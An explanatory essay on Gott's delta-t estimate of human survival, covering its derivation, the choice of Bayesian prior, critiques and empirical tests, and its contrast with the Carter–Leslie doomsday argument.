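# Gott's delta-t estimate of human survival and his case for colonizing space

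## Gott's estimate of how long humanity will last

In *Nature* on 27 May 1993, the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III estimated with 95% confidence that *Homo sapiens* will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. His only measurement was the age of the species, which he put at 200,000 years. He also assumed that whoever measures that age is living at no special point in the species' history. He did not study specific threats such as asteroids, nuclear weapons or disease.

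Gott uses the name "delta-t argument" for inferring how much longer a thing will last from how long it has lasted so far. He combined his estimate for humanity with a much shorter one for human spaceflight to argue for colonizing space. Writers usually class the delta-t argument as a "doomsday argument", along with one by the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie that counts human births instead of years.

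### From the Berlin Wall to a formula

Gott had the idea long before he wrote the paper. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalled visiting the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969, while on holiday in Europe between finishing at Harvard and starting at Princeton. The Wall was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East–West relations, and the timing of his holiday had nothing to do with the Wall going up or coming down. As far as he could tell, he was therefore seeing it at a random moment of its existence, with a 50% chance that the moment fell in the middle two quarters. The Wall's future would be three times as long as its past at the start of that period and a third as long at the end. Gott told a friend that the Wall would, with 50% likelihood, stand for more than 2⅔ years but less than 24. It came down in November 1989, twenty years later.

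This is thin evidence. A 50% prediction has an even chance of coming true, and people tell the story of this one because it did. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, quotes the 1993 paper on Stonehenge, another monument Gott first saw in 1969, when it was about 3,868 years old. The 95% version of the rule gives Stonehenge at least 99 more years from that visit, so even the lower bound can't be confirmed until 2068.

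Gott treats his visit as random because of the Copernican principle, the working assumption in astronomy that the observer's location is unlikely to be special. After Edwin Hubble found roughly equal numbers of galaxies receding in every direction, astronomers concluded that the view must be much the same from every galaxy, even though ours appeared to be at the centre of a great explosion. Gott defends the principle by arguing that there are only a few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is more likely to be in an ordinary one. He extends it to time with the temporal Copernican principle, the assumption that you do not observe a thing at a special moment in its history.

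The formula takes a few lines. Let t_p be the past duration, how long the thing has existed when you observe it, and t_f the future duration, how much longer it will exist. The fraction of its whole lifetime that has already gone by is then t_p/(t_p + t_f). If your observation falls at random, this fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and it has a 95% chance of lying in the middle 95% of that range, which leaves out 1/40 at each end:

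1/40 < t_p/(t_p + t_f) < 39/40

Turning the fractions upside down reverses the inequalities:

40/39 < 1 + t_f/t_p < 40

Subtract 1 throughout, multiply by t_p, and the result is Gott's 95% interval:

t_p/39 < t_f < 39 t_p

There is nothing sacred about 95%, as Monton and Kierland point out in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. The future lasts at least Y times as long as the past exactly when the elapsed fraction is 1/(1 + Y) or less, and for a fraction that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 the chance of that is simply 1/(1 + Y):

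P(t_f ≥ Y t_p) = 1/(1 + Y)

Setting Y to 1 gives a probability of one half, so the median future duration equals the past duration. Setting Y to 1/3 and to 3 gives 3/4 and 1/4, and the difference between them is the 50% chance Gott gave his friend in Berlin. Something has about one chance in a thousand of lasting at least another thousand times its past duration. The probability falls so slowly as Y grows that the average future duration is infinite, so only medians and intervals are useful here.

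### The interval for *Homo sapiens*

Humanity is 200,000 years old, so Gott's range for its remaining time runs from about 5,100 years (its age divided by 39) to 7.8 million years (its age multiplied by 39). The median is another 200,000 years. The same formula gives humanity a one in six chance of lasting more than another million years and a one in ten chance of lasting more than another 1.8 million.

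In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) defines the end of a thing as the point when it ceases to exist or when no one remains to observe it, whichever comes first. A wall might outlast its last visitor, but for humanity the two points nearly coincide, so the interval is in effect about extinction. A collapse of civilization that left some people alive would not count as the end. How descendants count is somewhat unclear. Gott speaks of *Homo sapiens*, while Monton and Kierland apply the same 200,000 years to intelligent life on Earth, which an intelligent species descended from ours would prolong even if *Homo sapiens* died out.

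Gott's lower bound of 5,100 years marks the point before which he gives extinction a 2.5% chance. His formula puts the chance at about 0.5% for the next thousand years and about 0.05% for the next century. The bound is easy to misread as a forecast of when humanity will end. Science Musings' *Astrophysicist's apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless* (1993) reproduces an Associated Press headline that told readers to repent because the end might be nearer than they thought. The figure also looks more precise than it is, because it comes from dividing a round 200,000 by 39.

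The estimated age of our species has since risen. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) places *Homo sapiens* in Africa more than 300,000 years ago, with the earliest individuals at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. An age of 300,000 years changes the 95% interval to between about 7,700 years and 11.7 million years more. Both bounds are half as large again as Gott's because they scale with the species' age. The Natural History Museum's *Oldest known Homo sapiens fossils discovered in Morocco* dates the remains to between 280,000 and 350,000 years ago, a range that puts the lower bound between roughly 7,200 and 9,000 years.

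A worse problem is that the species may have no starting date. According to Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues (2026) in *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, the defining features of *Homo sapiens* do not appear at one place or time. Fossils that mix modern and archaic traits date to about 315,000 years ago at Jebel Irhoud, 259,000 at Florisbad in South Africa and 233,000 at Omo Kibish in Ethiopia. Counting from the Omo Kibish date, Gott's method gives humanity another 6,000 to 9.1 million years.

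One could also start the count when our lineage split from that of the Neanderthals and Denisovans. Hublin and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the last common ancestor lived between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago, which would raise the lower bound to between about 14,000 and 20,000 years. *La nouvelle étude du crâne Yunxian 2 repousse les origines d'Homo sapiens* (Christian, 2025) reports a study of a skull from China suggesting that our species may have begun to emerge more than a million years ago. Starting the count a million years ago would give an interval of about 26,000 to 39 million years.

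Gott's own definition favors a later starting date, because he defines an intelligent species as one able to reason abstractly and to ask, for instance, how long it will last. Bones can't show when that ability arose. If it is only 100,000 years old, the interval shrinks to between 2,600 years and 3.9 million years. I think this is only a weak objection, because the candidate dates differ by at most about a factor of ten, while the upper end of Gott's interval is always 1,521 times the lower end.

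### What other species suggest

Gott adds humanity's past and estimated future to get a total lifetime of between 205,000 and 8 million years, and he observes that other species fit the same range. By his figures, *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals 300,000, *Tyrannosaurus rex* 2.5 million, and mammal species 2 million on average.

The first of these needs a small correction. *New Fossil Confirms a Human Ancestor Appeared 200,000 Years Earlier Than Expected* (Nield, 2026) describes an adult *Homo erectus* fossil from a quarry near Johannesburg that supports a first appearance about 2 million years ago, though the fragments are small and need further study. The last known population lived in Java a little over 100,000 years ago, so the span is closer to 1.9 million years. That is still well within Gott's range, but the match does little to confirm the delta-t argument,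 because about 88% of mammal species would last between 205,000 and 8 million years if their lifetimes follow the distribution Gott assigns them.

A more informative comparison uses only the mammal record and ignores the age of our species. Gott takes mammal lifetimes to be exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 million years. A species of any age then has a one in 2 million chance of going extinct each year, and its chance of surviving another t years is e^(−t/2,000,000).

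If a species' lifetime is exponentially distributed, its expected remaining lifetime is the same at every age. The forum post *If a typical mammalian species survives for ~1 million years* considers whether a species that has already survived 200,000 years of a typical million should be expected to last another 800,000 years or another million. It tentatively concludes that the answer is another million or slightly more. For a strictly exponential lifetime, the answer is the full million.

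The 95% interval runs from the time when the survival probability has dropped to 0.975 to the time when it has dropped to 0.025. These times are 0.0253 and 3.69 times the mean. With a mean of 2 million years, they are roughly 50,000 and 7.4 million years, the figures Gott reports.

| Further years | Chance of surviving that long, delta-t argument (age 200,000) | Chance of surviving that long, mammal record (mean 2 million) |
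|---|---|---|
| 5,100 | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| 50,000 | 80% | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 million | 17% | 61% |
| 2 million | 9% | 37% |
| 7.4 million | 2.6% | 2.5% |

Gott finds the similarity of the two intervals "sobering" because the delta-t argument does not assume that we are a typical mammal. Their upper ends nearly agree, at 7.8 and 7.4 million years, but their lower ends differ tenfold. The mammal record also gives a median of about 1.4 million more years, seven times Gott's.

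The reason is the yearly risk of extinction. On the delta-t argument, a 200,000-year-old species has about a one in 200,000 chance of ending in the coming year, ten times the mammal figure, and this chance falls as the species ages. The two survival curves differ at first but happen to cross a little above 7 million years, which is why the upper bounds are so similar.

The agreement does not hold for other estimates of how long mammal species last. Live Science's *How long do most species last before going extinct?* gives an average of 1 to 2 million years for mammals, but also cites a 2013 study that found an average of 3.21 million years for mammals of the past 65 million years. A mean of 1 million years gives an interval of 25,000 to 3.7 million years, and a mean of 3.21 million gives 81,000 to 11.8 million.

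Gott holds that actuarial data, meaning records of how long similar things have lasted, can give a narrower and better estimate than age alone. He uses age for humanity because nobody has records of other intelligent species. Which interval to prefer therefore depends on whether other mammals are similar enough to humans. If the dangers to humanity are mostly the old ones, such as disease and a changing climate, the mammal record is relevant and the delta-t argument underestimates humanity's chance of surviving the next 50,000 years. Gott thinks that people who stay on Earth face all of those dangers plus the ones they create themselves. The mammal record provides no evidence about the dangers people create, and humanity's age of 200,000 years provides no direct evidence about them either.

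### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes's theorem is the usual tool for working out how much we can learn from a single number like that, and Gott explains it with an example he adapted from Leslie. One urn holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and another holds a thousand, numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random without knowing which it is, draw one ball, and find that it is number 7.

Before the draw, each urn had a prior probability of 1/2. A prior is the probability you assign to a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The small urn yields ball 7 one time in ten, and the large urn one time in a thousand. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives the relative sizes of the posterior probabilities, the ones you should hold after the draw. The odds are now 100 to 1 that you have the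 small urn, a probability of about 99%.

The prior matters as much as the draw. Suppose you knew beforehand that someone had rigged the choice to make the large urn a thousand times as probable as the small one. Drawing ball 7 would still shift the odds by a factor of 100 towards the small urn, but the large urn would remain 10 times as probable.

For the human species, each possible total lifetime T corresponds to an urn, and the observed age corresponds to the ball. If you are equally likely to find yourself at any moment of the lifetime, the likelihood of a given age is proportional to 1/T for every T longer than that age, and zero for any shorter one. An age of 200,000 years therefore favours a total of 400,000 years over a total of 4 million by 10 to 1, before taking into account how plausible each total was to begin with.

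Gott did not specify a prior in his 1993 paper. A year later, in *Nature*, he supplied one proportional to 1/T, known as the Jeffreys prior, which reproduces his interval exactly. Critics, including Caves (2000) in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, deny that the resulting rule has anything like the general predictive power Gott claims for it.

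## Whether a known age justifies the prediction

Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, agrees with Gott that if you come across something in progress and have no idea when it began, you have a 95% chance of being in the middle 95% of its lifetime. But he objects that this may not hold once you learn the thing's age, and Gott needs the age to make his predictions.

If many things of the same kind start at dates spread evenly over time, half of those in progress today are in the first half of their lifetimes and one in forty is in its first fortieth, however their lifetimes vary. Gott's formula is correct for this whole group. But a prediction about an eight-year-old wall concerns only the members of the group that are eight years old. More or less than half of those may be in the first half of their lifetimes, depending on how long such walls tend to last.

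Caves gives the example of a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas 30 minutes after it starts. The prisoner wakes to find that the timer has been running for 20 minutes. Gott's formula gives an even chance that it will run for at least another 20 minutes, but the prisoner knows that only 10 remain.

Another of his examples is an excited atom that lasts 20 minutes on average and has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Gott's formula gives any such atom a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The true chance is about 95% for an atom that became excited a minute ago, 47% for one that did so 15 minutes ago, and 5% for one that did so an hour ago. The formula's estimate is too low for young atoms and too high for old ones, but the true chance averaged over all the atoms that are excited at a given moment is exactly 50%.

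Gott agrees that an atom's age makes no difference if you know its rate of decay. Monton and Kierland point out that he wrote this in 1994. He intends the delta-t argument for cases where nobody knows how long such things last, so the dispute is about what to believe when you know only a thing's age.

### The Jeffreys prior and length weighting

Even then, you need a prior for the total lifetime, T. In a letter to *Nature* in 1994, P. Buch worked out that Gott's formula requires the Jeffreys prior, 1/T. This prior gives lifetimes between 1 and 10 years the same weight as lifetimes between 10 and 100 years, or between 1 million and 10 million. Buch thought this counted against the formula, because the weights add up to infinity instead of 1. In his reply, Gott adopted the prior.

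The calculation is short. The likelihood of the observed age is also proportional to 1/T, so for every T longer than t_p:

posterior ∝ 1/T × 1/T = 1/T²

Scaling the posterior so that it adds up to 1 gives t_p/T², where t_p is the present age and T is the total lifetime. The chance that the total lifetime is at least (1 + Y) times the present age is then 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's formula. Caves agrees with Gott that the prior's infinite total is not a problem, since the posterior's total is finite. Monton and Kierland think the best argument for this prior, known as the Jeffreys prior, comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes proved that no other prior gives numerically the same predictions whether time is measured in minutes or years.

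Caves objects that the calculation leaves out length weighting, the correction for the fact that longer-lasting things are more likely to be in progress when you look. A wall that stands for 100 years is there to see on ten times as many days as a wall that stands for 10. Finding a wall at all should therefore raise the probability of each possible lifetime in proportion to T. Learning its age then multiplies that probability by 1/T, and the two factors cancel:

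prior × T × 1/T = prior

On this analysis, the age does nothing except rule out lifetimes shorter than itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Doomsday Argument* that he raised the same objection in 1997.

If you start from the Jeffreys prior and include length weighting, you end with a distribution proportional to 1/T. Its total is infinite even after you rule out lifetimes shorter than the known age, so it gives no prediction. To recover Gott's formula, you have to start from 1/T², which gives lifetimes between 1 and 10 years ten times the weight of lifetimes between 10 and 100.

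Some things may have lifetimes distributed somewhat as Gott's formula implies. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) examines Lindy's law, the observation that the longer something like a technology has existed, the longer it can be expected to last. If the expected remaining lifetime is proportional to age, the distribution of total lifetimes T must fall off as a power of T steeper than 1/T². Gott's formula is the limiting case, 1/T² itself.

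Caves accepts the 1/T² prior, and therefore Gott's formula, for a thing with no identifiable time scale, but he thinks such things are rare. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's formula gives it an even chance of lasting another 123 years. If an established journal has a constant risk of closing and lasts 60 more years on average, Caves calculates that the chance is 13%. A compromise in which the risk falls as the journal ages gives 30%. Caves defends using what you know about journals, but he doesn't defend any of these particular numbers.

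### Numbered trams and unfamiliar geysers

Gott answers the point about length weighting with a puzzle from Harold Jeffreys. A traveller is in an unfamiliar town where the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, and the first tram he sees is number 100. With a prior of 1/n for the number of trams, which is named after Jeffreys, the chance that the town has at least N trams is 100/N, so there is an even chance that it has 200 or more.

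Now suppose the traveller is in his hometown. More people come from large towns than from small ones, so he should weight each possible size by n, as Caves weights lifetimes by T. Gott accepts that this cancels the likelihood if the traveller knows how town sizes vary. If sizes follow an exponential distribution with a known rate λ, he learns from the tram number only that there are at least 100 trams. But Gott says that if the traveller doesn't know λ and gives it its own Jeffreys prior, the weighted prior for n is still proportional to 1/n, so the original answer doesn't change.

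The calculation works, with one repair. For a given λ, the proportion of towns with n trams is λe^(−λn), and the proportion of people who live in such towns is λ²ne^(−λn). Multiplying the second expression by the prior 1/λ and integrating over λ gives

∫ λn e^(−λn) dλ = 1/n

Gott leaves out the factor λ², and without it the integral is infinite. The factor matters because it makes the proportions add up to 1 separately for each λ. This means that living in a town counts as evidence about which town you are in, but not about how large towns are on average. If it counts as evidence about both, the integral becomes

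∫ n e^(−λn) dλ = 1

After the tram number, the posterior is then proportional to 1/n and has an infinite total, which is the result Caves's analysis gives.

So Gott's reply succeeds only if λ still has a Jeffreys prior after you account for being in one of the towns. For a wall this is doubtful, because a tourist could easily have arrived and found no wall, and is more likely to find one if walls last a long time. For humanity it depends on the self-indication assumption, the view that your existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers.

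Monton and Kierland make a similar reply more directly. They imagine a visitor to a park on another planet who knows nothing about how long geysers last. A clock beside one geyser shows that it has been erupting for 10 minutes, and a clock beside another shows 10 years. The visitor would not be surprised if the first stopped within a few minutes, but arriving just as the second stopped would be remarkable. They conclude that the visitor should expect the older geyser to last longer into the future.

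Monton and Kierland argue that the Jeffreys prior can describe the geysers erupting now instead of all the geysers there will ever be, in which case it already includes length weighting and needs no correction. The mathematics is the same as Caves's, since a prior of 1/T² for all geysers becomes 1/T for the ones in progress. The remaining question is whether a visitor who knows nothing should be indifferent about the scale of the geysers in front of him or of geysers in general. Monton and Kierland say that rationality does not require either. If they are right, someone who knows nothing may use Gott's formula, but nobody is obliged to accept it.

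They also doubt that anyone is ever so ignorant. The Sun's finite lifetime limits how long a geyser on Earth can erupt, so the formula must fail for one that has been erupting long enough. They therefore defend a weaker claim, that in many circumstances a greater age makes a longer future more likely. Even that has exceptions. If a tour bus takes you to a geyser to watch it start, and it has been erupting for ten minutes when you leave, you can't infer from this how much longer it will last, because you would have seen those ten minutes anyway.

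Some of the formula's appeal also comes from a different kind of reasoning. Gott observes that of the Seven Wonders of the World, the pyramids were by far the oldest when the list was made and are the only ones still standing. Monton and Kierland reply that this example may be persuasive because we think anything so old is probably well built. That inference is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of buildings, which the delta-t argument doesn't use.

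### Plays, leaders and dogs

Gott has tested his formula on things that end sooner than species do. On 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared, he listed the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway and telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. By the time of his 2007 paper, 40 had closed, all within the formula's 95% intervals. A press account quoted in the MetaFilter thread *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017) reported that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the intervals, and that two were still running.

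He also tested the formula on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day. Gott reports that it was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one undecided. That is a success rate of 94.6%, assuming that no leader stays in office past the age of 100.

The intervals are so wide that a correct prediction is only weak evidence for the formula. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the formula gave him between 3 days and 13.6 years more in office. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, compares checking such predictions to testing whether a coin is fair by seeing if 100 tosses produce between 1 and 99 heads. He suggests testing the formula's more specific predictions instead.

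The plays do well on one such test. A referee for Sober's paper took the 38 shows that had closed by the start of 2002, divided each run into twenty equal parts and noted which part contained 27 May 1993. The date fell in the first half of the run for 20 shows and in the second half for 18, and no twentieth contained it for more than four shows. Shows with a constant risk of closing would give the same even spread, as the excited atoms do, so the count doesn't establish Sober's suggestion that perhaps the longer a Broadway show has run, the longer it is likely to last.

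Caves designed a test to tell the two apart. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. Gott's formula gave each an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long. By the formula, Gott could expect to win $3,000 in total. He refused, saying "I don't do bets." In 2008 Caves confirmed that all six dogs had died before reaching twice their 1999 ages. The formula gives that outcome a 1 in 64 chance.

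Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that the formula should apply to all 24. Every dog outlived its lower limit, and only two puppies had any chance of outliving their upper limit, so he expected the formula to succeed for at least 92% of the dogs.

Making this defence means accepting Caves's main point. In a sample of mixed ages, the formula's errors about the young and the old cancel, as they do with the atoms. The same is true of people in Gott's own calculation, where the 95% interval would be right for 96% of everyone alive in 1993, but more often for the middle-aged than for the very young or very old. For a one-month-old baby, the formula gives a 2.5% chance of death within about 19 hours. A test of predictions from a known age has to compare things of the same age, for example by taking many plays that have run for exactly a year and counting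 how many last another year. *Homo sapiens* is a single case with a known age, so it is more like one dog from the list than the whole list.

One study that Gott cites does bear on known ages. Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle studied 2,256 leaders and found that time already in power predicted a leader's remaining time in power better than any other variable they examined. This supports Monton and Kierland's weaker claim for political leaders, but the finding rests on data about leaders and can't be extended to species without data about species.

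### What is known about humanity

Gott can set aside the cases of the timer and the dogs by saying that his formula applies only to people with no other relevant information. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom argues that this restriction also rules out applying it to humanity. Someone plotting to blow up Stonehenge tonight would be foolish to predict its future from its age, and we likewise have plenty of information that bears on our own survival. *Extinction of the human species*, a review from March 2025, gives examples of such information on both sides. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, but science has also made nuclear weapons possible and may produce something worse.

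In *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007), the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, adds a statistical reason for using such knowledge. With only one observation, even limited prior information strongly affects the posterior, so he thinks studying the problem is better than relying on an "almost valueless statistical inference".

Gott answers that, without records of other intelligent species, any prior based on our particular circumstances would be speculation. He claims only that he doesn't know the problem's time scale, not that it has none. As he says, people would derive very different priors from facts about nuclear weapons. That disagreement is a reason for less confidence in any one interval, but it doesn't make the Jeffreys prior correct.

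Sober doubts that our being the only intelligent species on record matters so much, since we have information about the lifetimes of many other species. He also argues that Gott's assumption that we observe our species at a random moment in its history is an empirical claim that needs evidence, and that the evidence on extinction counts against it. Gott's formula implies that older species will probably outlast younger ones, but in 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen assembled evidence that the risk of extinction within a group of organisms does not depend on age. Sober concedes that these data concern genera and families rather than species.

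Monton and Kierland find Sober's position too strict. If he had no data on geysers, he would have to be no more surprised to see one stop after millions of years than after a few seconds. They also think it is reasonable to use Gott's formula until data are available. That is a fair defence of the visitor to the park, but some data on extinction are already available.

In another letter to *Nature* in 1994, Steven Goodman argued that ignorance doesn't justify equal probabilities. If you know nothing about how many years a thing will last, you also know nothing about the square root of that number, and spreading probability evenly over one spreads it unevenly over the other. Gott replied that some appeals to indifference are valid and that the Copernican principle is one of them. The Jeffreys prior avoids the square-root problem because it keeps the same form for any power of T, but it doesn't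 determine which lifetime to apply it to.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) analyses the total number of humans instead of years, using a likelihood of 1/N that corresponds to Gott's 1/T, and applies it to both *Homo sapiens* and the whole genus *Homo*. Doing the same with years produces conflicting predictions. The genus is about 2 million years old and we are its only living species, so both will end on the same day unless we leave descendants of another species. Yet Gott's formula gives a 20% chance that they end within 50,000 years if you start from the age of the species, and a 2.4% chance if you start from the age of the genus. Someone who knows both ages needs a reason to prefer one, which the formula doesn't provide.

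We can learn something from humanity's age without treating the present as a random moment. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked which yearly risks of natural extinction are compatible with our having survived for 200,000 years. They assumed the risk is constant, as Gott does for mammals. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they ruled that risk out with near certainty. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so they considered the true risk likely to be lower. Using the 2 million years of the genus *Homo* instead lowers the 1 in 87,000 figure to 1 in 870,000.

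These figures are compatible with Gott's lower bound. A constant annual risk of 1 in 87,000 gives a 94% chance of surviving another 5,100 years, close to Gott's 97.5%, and a lower risk gives a higher chance. But the method gives no equivalent of his upper bound of 7.8 million years. A long past is evidence against high risks, but it leaves every low risk possible, however long a future that risk implies. Gott's upper bound comes from the assumption that we are unlikely to be very early in our history, which length weighting removes.

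Survival is not entirely straightforward evidence about extinction risk, because nobody could study that risk if humans had died out before they were able to. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by assuming that a species develops the ability to study its own past at a random time after it appears. They found that if the ability arises in a single step, with the same chance each year, correcting for the bias raises their limits on extinction risk by less than a factor of two. If the risk were high, the few species that developed the ability would mostly have done so quickly, and would look back on a short past. The bias becomes severe only if developing the ability early is almost impossible, which they consider implausible.

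More seriously, their result covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, which excludes nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, even the lower figure implies an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 that year. This is more than four times the highest natural risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow, and more than sixty times the yearly risk that Gott's formula gives for a species of our age. The estimate is rough, but it uses information about a danger that did not exist for most of our past.

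## How Gott's argument differs from the Carter–Leslie doomsday argument

The Carter–Leslie argument begins with your own estimate of how many humans there will ever be, based on what you know about nuclear weapons, asteroids and other dangers. You then adjust that estimate for your birth rank, your position in the order of all human births.

In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom works through a case with only two possible totals, 200 billion humans or 200 trillion. Suppose you give the smaller total a 5% chance, and your birth rank is about 60 billion. If you are equally likely to be any human who ever lives, your chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and a thousand times less on the larger. The probability of the smaller total becomes

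0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.98

Olum (2000) points out in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that the smaller total becomes nearly certain unless its prior probability was about one in a thousand or less.

Leslie argues from how typical your place in human history would be. You may be among the first 0.00001% of people ever to live if humanity spreads through the Galaxy, but your place is quite typical if humanity dies out soon. The population has grown so fast that, by Olum's figure, about a tenth of everyone ever born is alive now. Leslie doesn't conclude that the end is near, since someone who was extremely confident of a long future can remain fairly confident. He hopes that people who accept the argument will work harder on disarmament and on warning systems for meteors.

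Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but did not publish it at the time. Leslie, who had heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler, published it in 1989, and the physicist Holger Nielsen published a version that same year. Bostrom credits Gott with discovering it independently. Gott knew of Leslie's and Nielsen's work by the time his own paper appeared, since *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott 1993) cites three papers by Leslie and one by Nielsen.

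### Your prior or Gott's

Leslie's argument requires readers to supply their own prior probability of early extinction, such as 5%. Gott's formula requires only humanity's age, because it already assumes the Jeffreys prior. Monton and Kierland point out that Gott's argument can therefore be the more optimistic of the two. Someone who thinks humanity has almost no chance of lasting another million years would have to raise that chance to 1 in 6 on adopting his formula, and someone who expects an even chance of extinction this century would have to lower it to about 1 in 2,000.

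The Carter–Leslie argument can only make pessimists about human survival more pessimistic. The likelihood of your birth rank is 1/N for a total of N humans, so the argument always shifts probability from larger totals to smaller ones, whatever your prior. Gott's estimate can reassure pessimists, but that reassurance is only as good as his reasons for setting aside their grounds for pessimism.

The built-in prior also lets Gott state an interval with a lower and an upper limit. Carter and Leslie only show how to adjust the probabilities you already hold, so the result depends on those probabilities. If you were 99.9999% sure of the total of 200 trillion, you would still be 99.9% sure of it after taking your birth rank into account.

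### Years, births and person-years

Gott's best-known interval is in years, while Carter and Leslie count births. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* puts the number of births so far at about 117 billion and the current rate at 132 million a year. Gott's rule then gives a 95% chance of between 3 billion and 4.6 trillion more births. At a constant birth rate, those births would take between 23 and 35,000 years, with a median of about 890. Another Scientific American article gives only an upper limit, also at 95%, of 17,100 years.

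| Further years | Chance of lasting that long, counting years | Chance of lasting that long, counting births |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.95% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 47% |
| 5,100 | 97.5% | 15% |
| 35,000 | 85% | 2.5% |
| 200,000 | 50% | 0.4% |

The same rule gives humanity a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction within a century when applied to years, and a 1 in 10 chance when applied to births. The two columns differ because the birth rate has risen. The 117 billion births over 200,000 years average only 585,000 a year, and today's rate is about 226 times that, so every forecast in the births column is shorter than its counterpart in years by that factor.

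Bostrom argues for measuring time in births rather than years, using a "population clock" that advances by one unit with each birth. His reason is that most of the people born so far lived late in the history of the species, so a random person is more likely to find themselves at a late date than at an early one. If the population levels off at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, his figure of 60 billion births so far gives a 75% chance that the species ends within 1,200 years.

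Gott also considered births. According to Olum, he estimated that 70 billion people had been born and that between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion were still to come, so the birth rate of the time was unlikely to continue for more than 19,000 years. Humanity passed the lower limit of 1.8 billion further births about 13 years after Gott's paper appeared.

Gott uses the temporal Copernican principle to defend counting years rather than births. Yet in 1997 he also observed that most births occur in crowded centuries, so you should expect to find yourself in one. Bostrom counts births for this reason, which is hard to reconcile with treating your place in history as a random draw from all the years. A tourist may visit the Berlin Wall at a random point in its existence, but a person is more likely to be born when many people are being born.

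Both forecasts can come true if the population collapses without dying out. For humanity to last another 200,000 years and produce only another 117 billion people, births would have to average 585,000 a year, as they have in the past. With lifespans of 80 years, the population would be about 47 million. Bostrom likewise allows that the forecast based on births is compatible with millions of years of survival if the population falls drastically or people live much longer.

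Besides years and births, the argument can count person-years, as the forum post *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* does, which gives a long life more weight than a short one. The post estimates that humans have lived one to two trillion person-years so far, more than a fifth of them since 1900. A population of 7 billion would live that many again in only about 200 years.

The difference in priors is easier to see when both arguments count births. With 60 billion births so far, Gott's formula gives a 0.03% chance that the total will reach 200 trillion or more, regardless of a person's prior beliefs. In Bostrom's example, someone who initially gave that total a 95% chance would still give it about 2% after applying the Carter–Leslie argument.

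### Colonizing the Galaxy and the reference class

Like Leslie, Gott counts people when he considers whether humans will colonize the whole Galaxy. He estimates that colonization would multiply the current population by about a billion, which would put you in the first billionth of all humans. He therefore puts the chance of this at about one in a billion, although he thinks there is a 50% chance of settling a second planet.

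The choice of prior makes little practical difference at this scale. Suppose you think humanity is equally likely to end at twice the number of births so far or to fill the Galaxy and reach a billion times the number so far. On the Carter–Leslie argument, your birth rank cuts the chance of filling the Galaxy to 1 in 500 million. If you had started 99% sure that humanity would fill the Galaxy, the chance would still be only about 1 in 5 million.

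Gott uses the same reasoning against people who expect space travel, genetic engineering or computers to secure our future. If a discovery guaranteed intelligent life another billion years, nearly all intelligent observers would live after it. You would probably be one of them, so Gott asks why you are not an intelligent machine or a genetically engineered being.

But somebody has to live in the century of such a discovery, and Gott's question would mislead everyone who did. Scientific American makes a similar objection, using the example of an early human who reasons this way and underestimates our future by millennia. The usual defence is that such people are a small minority of everyone who could ever ask the question. This is true, but it supports the forecast only if you may treat yourself as a random member of the whole group.

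The choice of reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a random draw, affects both arguments. Gott's question presupposes that you could have been a machine. Scientific American asks why the class should exclude Neanderthals or intelligent aliens, and whether descendants who no longer resemble us would count as human or as our extinction.

Olum shows how much can depend on who belongs in your reference class. In his thought experiment, God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees are in your reference class, this was unlikely on tails, and you should be 99% sure of heads. If they are not, the chance of heads is still one half. To choose between these answers, you would need to know whether chimpanzees are enough like you to count, even though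 you already know you are human.

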